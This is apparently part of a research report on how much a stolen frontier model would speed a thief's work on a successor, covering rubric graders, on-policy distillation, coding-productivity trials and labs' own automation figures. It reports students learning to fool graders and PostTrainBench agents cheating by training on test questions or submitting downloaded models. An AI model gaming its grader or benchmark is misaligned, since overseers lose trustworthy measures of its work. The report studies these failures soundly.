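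Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *QUBRIC* why this should work. A grader has to know the science to judge whether an answer "provides a scientifically accurate explanation" of why water expands when it freezes, but a much weaker grader can check whether the answer mentions hydrogen bonding. A developer can therefore run an expensive model once per prompt to write the rubric, and use a cheap one for the many thousands of individual grades. This requires narrow prompts, since no list can cover every good answer to "explain machine learning". When Zhang and colleagues rewrote vague prompts as specific scenarios, their student model's score on a test of difficult requests rose from 71.0 to 76.5, whereas rubrics for the original prompts lowered it to 68.6.

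The best evidence on whether a stolen model would grade better than a free one comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026), in which several models graded the same answers. The table shows how often each model's verdicts matched the majority vote of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Grader | Medical | Science |
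|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% |

GPT-OSS-120B is free to download, and it agreed with the panel almost as often as GPT-5 did. On this evidence, a thief would gain very little by replacing a good open-weight grader with a stolen one. But the graded answers came from a student with only 7 billion weights, whose mistakes are presumably easier to spot than a frontier student's. GPT-5 is also well behind today's best models. A stolen frontier model might grade better than an open-weight one on research plans that only the strongest models can follow, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test plans that hard.

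### Students that learn to fool the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader accepts, including its mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this with one reward model standing in for human judgement and other reward models that imitated it. They trained students against the imitations. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts, the students' true score first rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula for the curve:

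$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

R is the true score, and d is the square root of a standard distance between the student's output probabilities before and after training. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data used to train it. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If a better grader raises α/β from 3 to 4, the developer can move the student 2.7 times as far from its starting point before further training lowers the true score.

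Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern with rubrics. They trained identical students with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they measured what share of the rubric items for which the student had just started to earn credit were unanimously rejected by the three frontier models. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On HealthBench, the weak grader's student peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the strong grader's student was still improving when training ended.

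The student's most common trick was to supply only one of the two things a rubric item asked for, and the grader gave it credit anyway. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

However, a strong grader cannot make up for a bad rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked frontier models to compare answers without the rubric, the models preferred the student's answers from before training, which were less complete but more accurate and more concise.

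Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, reports an even worse case. Wang trained student models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics problems, using graders that saw the student's solution but not the right answer. None of the 12 combinations of student and grader raised average accuracy by more than 4 percentage points, which is roughly what chance could produce. Yet the share of answers that one grader accepted rose from 57% to 91%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger student gained 5.4 points. Within a model family, bigger graders were harder to fool, but the best still accepted about half of the wrong answers by the end of training. These models are very small, and a frontier grader would surely catch most errors in school arithmetic.

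A stolen grader would still be open to exploitation on harder material. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained students with two kinds of grader. Students soon learned to exploit the graders that gave a score straight away. Those trained with graders that wrote out their reasoning first earned very high scores from GPT-OSS-120B, the study's standard of quality. On inspection, some of these students had discovered a style of answer that impressed strong models without helping the user. It worked on GPT-4.1 too, although the student had only 8 billion weights. A thief who relies on a stolen grader would still need people, or at least unrelated models, to check what the student writes.

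Liu and colleagues used as many chips to run the grader as to train the student, four servers for each, even though their graders were small. A frontier model reading every attempt could easily use more compute than the rest of the training. A developer can avoid this by having the strong model score a sample and training a small grader on the results. Liu and colleagues did this and found that the small grader needed to learn from the strong model's written reasoning as well as its scores. A thief can read a stolen model's reasoning, but anyone can download GPT-OSS-120B and read its reasoning too.

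### What the student takes from its grader

Training with a better grader doesn't simply transfer the grader's knowledge to the student model. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 or 8 billion weights to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0.5, and a wrong answer earned 0. During training, some students were graded against the answer key, some by Claude Sonnet 5.5, and others by models about their own size.

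On new questions, the better graders' knowledge gave students about one extra correct answer in a hundred. Students trained with the answer key or with Sonnet chose which questions to attempt no better than the untrained model did when it sampled 32 answers and stayed silent if they disagreed. Yue and Vance's explanation is that a reward can only select among answers the student already gives. A teacher's worked solution, unlike a score, can contain a step that the student would never have found.

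The graders' biases passed to the students much more easily. Among 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state such as Yugoslavia. The student got 12 of them right, and a strict grader rejected 11 of those. Afterwards, on questions outside the training set, the student refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it had retained the information. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate looked normal, so a developer watching those figures would have missed the problem.

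Short factual questions are close to the worst case for learning from a grader, since a student can't work out the name of a capital city by reasoning. Skills that carry over from one problem to the next, such as checking a calculation, might be easier to learn from scores. Yue and Vance found that graders spread habits of form. For example, a grader that rewarded long answers led to long answers everywhere.

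Using several graders did not solve the problem here. Four graders from four companies tended to reject the same correct answers, and a majority vote of five rejected much the same ones. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models and found, more broadly, that stronger models make more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also showed that graders favour models that resemble them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Across nine graders, the average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84. When they controlled for differences in accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. A student trained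 on a stolen model's answers will come to resemble that model, so a thief who also uses the stolen model to grade the student will probably get scores that are too high.

### Labelling web pages

A developer that wants to filter the web can't afford to have a large model read all of it. The FineWeb-Edu collection of 2024 made a cheaper method popular. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face describe asking Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a small classifier to predict those ratings, ran it over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, and kept the pages that scored 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

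To measure the gain from filtering, two models with under 2 billion weights were trained on equal amounts of text. The one trained only on the filtered pages scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, compared with 33% for the other. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 57%, compared with 46%.

Labelling has since become routine. Alibaba's Qwen team says in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) that it labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, subject and safety, and used the labels to choose its mixture of training text. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, says that most distillation is mundane work like this, in which a model uses many tokens to process existing data. He adds that many models can do this work, although one tends to be best.

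A stolen frontier model would save very little here. If Penedo and colleagues' pages were of ordinary length, the large model read about 570 million tokens. That would cost less than $3,000 at RAND's rate, and the model they used was free. Better ratings might help a bit, but the small classifier can only learn the coarser part of them. Some useful labels don't need a teacher. Zhang and colleagues had their student try the prompts and kept only those on which it succeeded 20% to 50% of the time.

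### Whose attempts, and whose scores

Lambert argues that distillation becomes harder as reinforcement learning grows in importance, because most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts, and the student model has to generate them itself (researchers call this "on-policy" training). Another model's answers can't replace these attempts, because they don't contain the mistakes the student makes.

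In reinforcement learning, a student model learns from its own attempts, but a stronger model is still useful for grading them. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek's reported use of Claude as a grader supported a live training run, because the access was spread over so many accounts. A thief would not need those accounts and could run the grader in the same data centre as the student.

Someone who holds the teacher's weights can also go further than a single score per attempt. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher reads it, calculating at every token how likely it would have been to write the same thing. Each token then gets its own score:

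$$s_t=\log p_T(x_t)-\log p_S(x_t)$$

Here p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student gave to token x_t, given everything before it. If the student gave a token a probability of 40% and the teacher only 10%, the score is −1.39, and training makes that token less likely. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher 60%, the score is +1.10. An answer of 5,000 tokens yields 5,000 scores, where ordinary reinforcement learning yields one. Having the teacher score an answer is also cheaper than having it write one, because it can process the whole text at once.

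In its 2025 report, the Qwen team compared ordinary reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation as ways to further improve a student with 8 billion weights that had already trained on a larger model's worked answers. The first two columns of scores are percentages.

| | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting student | 55.0 | 42.0 | – |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
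| After on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation produced a better student with a tenth of the chip time. The company Thinking Machines (2025) got a similar result in *On-Policy Distillation*, raising an 8-billion-weight student from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 in about 150 steps. It estimated that training on more worked answers would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computing power to reach the same score.

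The Qwen figures are also weak evidence that token-by-token scores can teach a student something new. The starting student solved 90.0% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning did not change that figure, while distillation raised it to 93.3%. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference is one problem.

A thief would gain more from this than from any other use of a grader. A tenfold saving on 18,000 chip-hours is worth only about $32,000 at $2 an hour, but frontier developers spend vastly more on reinforcement learning. If the ratio held at that scale, a thief could bring a new base model up to the stolen model's level of reasoning in a fraction of the usual time. A paying customer can't do the same because they don't see the teacher's probabilities.

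There are three reasons to expect less than a tenfold saving. The Qwen student was much smaller than its teacher, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a student as large as a frontier model. The method also pulls the student towards the teacher's choices, so it helps the successor catch up with the stolen model faster but does little to help it surpass that model. And, like distillation in pretraining, it needs both models to split text into the same tokens. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a method called SimCT for models that split text differently, as well as attempts to work without the teacher's probabilities.

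Without the theft, the same developer could distil from the best open-weight model and then continue with ordinary reinforcement learning. The theft would save only the training needed to get from the open-weight model's level to the stolen model's. That could still be a lot of computing power, since the last stretch of reinforcement learning is likely to use the most.

### Grading a stronger successor

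If the thief's project goes well, the student will at some point become better than the stolen model that grades it.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a strong model on labels from a much weaker one and found that it often became more accurate than its supervisor. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, the best method brought GPT-4 to roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, but it worked much less well for training reward models.

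The usual measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of open-weight models on 15 tasks. The supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy, and the students that learned from them averaged 82.5%. The ceiling, which is the accuracy of the same students when trained on correct labels, was 86.3%, so the students recovered about 46% of the gap between the supervisors and the ceiling. Students gained most when they and their supervisors made different mistakes, which is another reason for a thief not to build the successor too closely on the stolen model.

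Results vary widely between tasks. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a standard method with GPT-2 as supervisor recovered 61% of the gap on science questions but −11% on yes-or-no reading questions, where the student did worse than its supervisor. The paper's improved method recovered 65% and 15%.

All these students learned from a fixed set of labels. A weak grader causes more trouble in reinforcement learning, because the student keeps producing new answers and training rewards the bad ones that the grader misses. Wang quotes earlier researchers who expect such exploitation to get worse when the grader is weaker than the student. Wang's results suggest that the grader's skill at telling right answers from wrong ones matters at least as much as the gap between the two models. But the only grader smaller than its student could solve the problems about as well as the student,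 so that case provides little evidence either way.

A capable student model may not need a stronger grader. Yue and Vance rewarded a student for giving the answer that most of its samples from before training had agreed on. This used no labels and no other model, yet the student's reward on new questions was only 0.2 points lower, on a scale of 100, than that of students trained with the answer key. The method fails when the student is confidently wrong, and it needs short answers that a program can compare.

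A program scores mathematics and programming tasks with checkable answers, as it did for R1-Zero. The stolen model contributes nothing to the grading, so its age doesn't matter, and a thief could use such tasks to train a successor far beyond it.

That training may not carry over to other work. Zhang and colleagues tested student models on legal, moral and narrative reasoning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics moved the average score from 56.4 to 56.1, while training with their rubrics raised it to 62.7. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes an experiment in which a mixture of checkable answers and rubrics worked better than either alone. A thief would therefore want a model grader for open-ended work. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-235B as their grader, which anyone can download.

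## Trials of AI help with code and experiments

Besides supplying data and grades, a stolen model can help engineers build its successor. Researchers have measured this kind of help often, but mostly in ordinary software work and with models anyone can pay to use.

### Tasks, projects and progress

A faster engineer doesn't automatically mean an earlier model. It helps to keep three things apart:

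- A task is one piece of work, such as fixing a bug or writing the script for an experiment.
- A project is a finished whole, such as a released program or an experiment whose result the team trusts. It also includes deciding what to do, checking the work and waiting for results.
- Progress means that the next model reaches a given level sooner. Many projects add little to it because the idea they test turns out not to work.

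Suppose a team takes ten weeks to test a new training method, with three weeks of coding, five of training runs and two of analysis. An AI assistant that halves the coding time cuts the project to eight and a half weeks, a saving of 15%. If the method fails, the test doesn't improve the successor, but the team can start on its next idea a week and a half earlier.

Trials with individual developers measure performance on individual tasks. Records from companies and code-sharing sites give some information about whole projects. No trial has measured progress on a frontier model, but a few tests come closer by having AI train a small model and scoring the result.

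### Trials on single tasks

In a trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete jobs with AI than without it (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The trial was run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real jobs, of about two hours each, on large open-source programs that they had worked on for an average of five years. Each job was assigned at random to be done with or without AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

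The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Engineers' own impressions are therefore weak evidence of a speed-up, whether they work for a thief or for a frontier AI company. AI had less room to help in this setting because the developers knew their code very well and their projects had strict standards. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or later models.

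METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both estimates are very uncertain, with ranges from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers ran several agents (models that carry out a series of steps on their own) at once and did other work in the meantime, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken.

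The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes keeping back tasks that were important, daunting, or large and open-ended. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the second trial, allows for this kind of selection and estimates a speed-up of about 20%, compared with 6% overall. This gain is modest even though the values used were deliberately chosen to lean high, but nobody knows how much AI helps the developers who wouldn't take part.

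### More code, but not many more releases

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that output should double within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to check. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

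AI probably explains only part of that rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. Because the company put no limit on AI spending, He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

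The extra code doubled the reviewers' load. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, but that measure misses many kinds of defect.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from roughly 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

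*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also looked at finished products. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a numbered, packaged version of a program.

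| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |

Adding agents that work unsupervised to these two brought the total gain to about 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases. App stores also received more new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise during the first three months after launch.

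Demirer and colleagues put the shrinking gains down to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that effort. For a single stage, a standard production function with this elasticity gives:

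$$G=\left(s\,a^{-3}+1-s\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here G is the factor by which the stage's output grows when the supply of code is multiplied by a and human effort stays the same, and s is the share of the stage's value that comes from code at the start. If s is one half, doubling the supply of code raises output by 21%, and either ten times as much code or an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%.

On those assumptions, if a free model doubles the thief's supply of code and the stolen one would multiply it by ten, the theft adds about 4% to the stage's output. It would add much more if the stolen model could also take over reviewing and deciding, because human effort would then no longer limit output.

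### Agents that train models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do post-training without help. Each agent gets a small base model, one benchmark to improve on, a single high-end chip and ten hours. It finds or writes training data, chooses a method and submits a trained model. Across four base models and seven benchmarks, the best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions of the same base models scored 51.1%.

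Even the 23.2% somewhat overstates what the agents achieved. The base models reached 18.1% without further training when the prompt included a few worked examples, so part of the gain may have come from teaching the models what form an answer should take. The agents did best on narrow jobs. One trained Google's Gemma 3 to score 89% at issuing correctly formatted commands to other software, compared with 67% for Google's own version, which Google had trained for many uses.

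Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model and submitting it. A thief who left a stolen model to run experiments would need people to check what it had done.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on a different kind of post-training work, removing faults such as flattery, deception and made-up claims from models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and five worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and saw the score before trying again. The rules barred training on answers from a stronger model. For all ten faults, the model trained with the top method scored better than the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never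 seen.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 researchers, all with published work on these faults, up to eight hours each to propose a method. On the seven faults that the researchers covered, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. The comparison favors the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts.

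A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to a thief's situation. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly stronger than Sonnet 5 on a general index of ability. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with around 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72% after Anthropic's full training.

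So a model can do useful post-training on a successor that is a little better than itself, which a thief would need once its own model had overtaken the stolen one. But the early version already had some training against such faults, and the researchers chose both the faults and the audit. Correcting faults is also different from making a model more capable. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that noticeably reduced models' capabilities, but they did not ask the agents to improve them.

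### Research without a score to improve

Agents do much worse when there is no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented chips. One of each original paper's authors then graded the agent's attempt.

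The agents handled all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashed servers and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the original authors. They then dropped the best ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers recommended rejection, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The human graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

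A second attempt at one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, except that this agent spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days.

The trial covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Still, both papers were clearly rejected. This evidence suggests that a model of this standard would give a thief capable help with research engineering, but the thief would still need good researchers to choose the ideas and notice when one had failed.

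### A stronger assistant against a weaker one

Nearly all the workplace figures compare AI with no AI, whereas a thief would be replacing a weaker assistant with a stronger one.

METR's two trials allow a rough estimate of how much newer AI tools speed up work compared with older ones. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with the AI tools of early 2025 as without AI. With later tools, they took 0.82 times as long for the developers who returned for the second trial. Dividing 0.82 by 1.19 gives 0.69, so the newer tools would have cut task time by about 31% compared with the older ones. But both figures are uncertain, the trials used different tasks, and the returning developers had several more months of practice with AI by the second trial.

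Demirer and colleagues followed developers who started using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release. The increase in their commits shrank and levelled off while Opus 4 and then Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then grew sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. Developers who had adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the model behind it stayed the same, did not see a similar rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the gains from agents grew more because the models improved than because developers had practice.

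He and colleagues could not confirm this at their company. Output rose around each new model's release, but it rose just as much around a date in August 2025 they chose because no new model came out then. The growth might reflect heavier use of AI in general. Neither study compared similar developers using a stronger and a weaker model in the same months, which would settle the question.

PostTrainBench tests different models on the same task. The most recent scores are in *TrainExplorer* (2026), which tested agents on three base models. The table gives results for one of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, as percentages.

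| Who did the post-training | Average | Commands to software | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 47.0 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5 | 93.5 | 13.6 |
| Alibaba | 44.8 | 84.0 | 49.2 |

Kimi K3, which is free to download, did about as well as Opus 4.8 and better than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best closed model in the table, improved the base model by 32 points, about a quarter more than Kimi K3's 26. The gap was wider in March, when Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% and the best open-weight agent, GLM-5, scored 13.9%, but those figures average four base models, so they aren't directly comparable. A stolen model a full generation ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol would presumably do better than any of these.

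The software around the model can matter as much as the model. Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in OpenAI's agent software but only 7.7% in an open-source alternative. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several projects that have since raised scores by giving the agent a more structured routine. Stolen weights do not include such software, but the public versions are easy to get. Kimi K3 earned its score running in Claude Code. A thief could also spend the effort on better software for a free model.

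Tests of public models may understate what a thief would gain. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so they could not test it. Someone with the weights might be able to undo such a limit, as with other guardrails. None of these trials measured how much better the model would then be at research than the limited version or the best open-weight model.

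### From ordinary software to a frontier model

The people who train frontier models probably have more in common with the most active developers on GitHub, and with the experts in METR's first trial, than with the average user. In Demirer and colleagues' data, agents raised commits by 62% among the most active developers and by 217% among the least active quarter. He and colleagues, however, found a gain of 44% in code projects started since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, and much of the code for training models is fairly new.

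Mistakes also do more damage in model training. A bug in an app usually shows up when somebody uses it, but a training run with a bug in its code can finish and produce a slightly worse model. The team may then blame the method and drop a good idea. He and colleagues' main evidence that quality held up is a count of the changes that developers later undo, and that count would miss most of these errors.

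At full scale, agents also lose one of their main advantages, the ability to try many methods quickly. Chen and colleagues' agents could try about 150 methods per fault because each training run took half an hour. A full-scale run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so the team has to predict from small experiments which ideas will work at that scale. Chen and colleagues expect a similar slowdown with faults that appear only after days of work, and suggest training models to forecast the results of experiments.

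How much these results matter depends on how much of frontier developers' work is open-ended research and how much is raising scores on measures that are already defined. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know the split. If the work is mostly raising scores, agents can already do a fair share of it, but freely available agents can do much of it too. If it is mostly open-ended research, a stolen model would bring the successor forward by much only if it were clearly better than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol at judging what to try.

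## AI developers' own measurements of models helping to build successors

Frontier developers use their strongest models, including unreleased ones, to build the next generation, so they can see what the trials could not. Several now publish figures on this. Most of the figures come from the company that sells the model, and in some cases the company's own models did the rating.

### What Anthropic counts

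The fullest set of figures is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

| Measure | Result | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged lines of code that Claude wrote | over 80% (May 2026) | Anthropic's attribution software |
| Lines merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times (second quarter of 2026) | A simple count |
| Output with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | 4 times (median, March 2026) | 130 research staff, about themselves |
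| Success in the most open-ended coding sessions | 76% (May 2026) | A Claude model |

Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code, meaning code that has gone into the company's production codebase, was in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic considers 80% a cautious figure for that share, because its software misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining lines had no human author either. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. All these figures count lines, so a line that changes the colour of a button counts as much as one that fixes a training run.

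Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The time saved may not bring the next model any closer, since no one had planned to do that work.

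The staff survey asked only about projects people would have worked on anyway, which avoids this problem. However, METR's first trial showed that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat below 4. METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

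Anthropic counts a coding session as a success if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. The success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months. These rates may be somewhat too high, because Claude also grades the sessions and AI graders tend to give higher scores to models that resemble them.

### Jobs with a score to improve

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

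Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. A frontier developer's engineers have presumably already removed most of the obvious waste from their own training code.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, described in 2025, gives an idea of how much improvement is still possible in training code. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, runs each version, scores it automatically and builds further changes on the best ones. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. The operation must therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

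MiniMax, one of the Chinese developers whose budgets Denain and Wu examined, described in March 2026 how its M2.7 model took part in its own development. The company says M2.7 could handle 30% to 50% of a reinforcement-learning research team's workflow, including launching experiments, reading logs and fixing code, while researchers made the critical decisions. In one trial, M2.7 revised the agent software around a model for more than 100 rounds without help. In each round it analysed failures, changed the software, tested the result and kept or reversed the change. Scores on MiniMax's internal tests rose by 30%. The revisions improved how the model worked as an agent but did not change its weights.

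Claude has also worked on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a research problem from the earlier discussion of graders. Two Anthropic researchers spent about a week on it and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's ceiling. Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours of work, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. A developer would need the result to hold for production-scale models, but it did not carry over cleanly to them.

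### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index. It rates different kinds of AI research and development on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close direction, while at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

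By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above, but none was rated AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. It used its own models to make them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method other companies could follow.

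The index measures the share of tasks that Claude leads, not how fast the work goes, so it would still be 26% if every task took as long as before.

OpenAI made a similar claim the same month in *Research acceleration*. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. They had to step in during more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards that goal.

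Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can judge what to try next, which Kirgis and colleagues found to be a weakness in their agents. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the session up to that point, and asked for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

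Those moments were chosen because the researcher had gone wrong, so the researcher's decisions were easy to improve on. In another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude could therefore often help a researcher who had gone wrong, but always following its suggestions would have replaced many good decisions with worse ones.

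### How much faster the models improve

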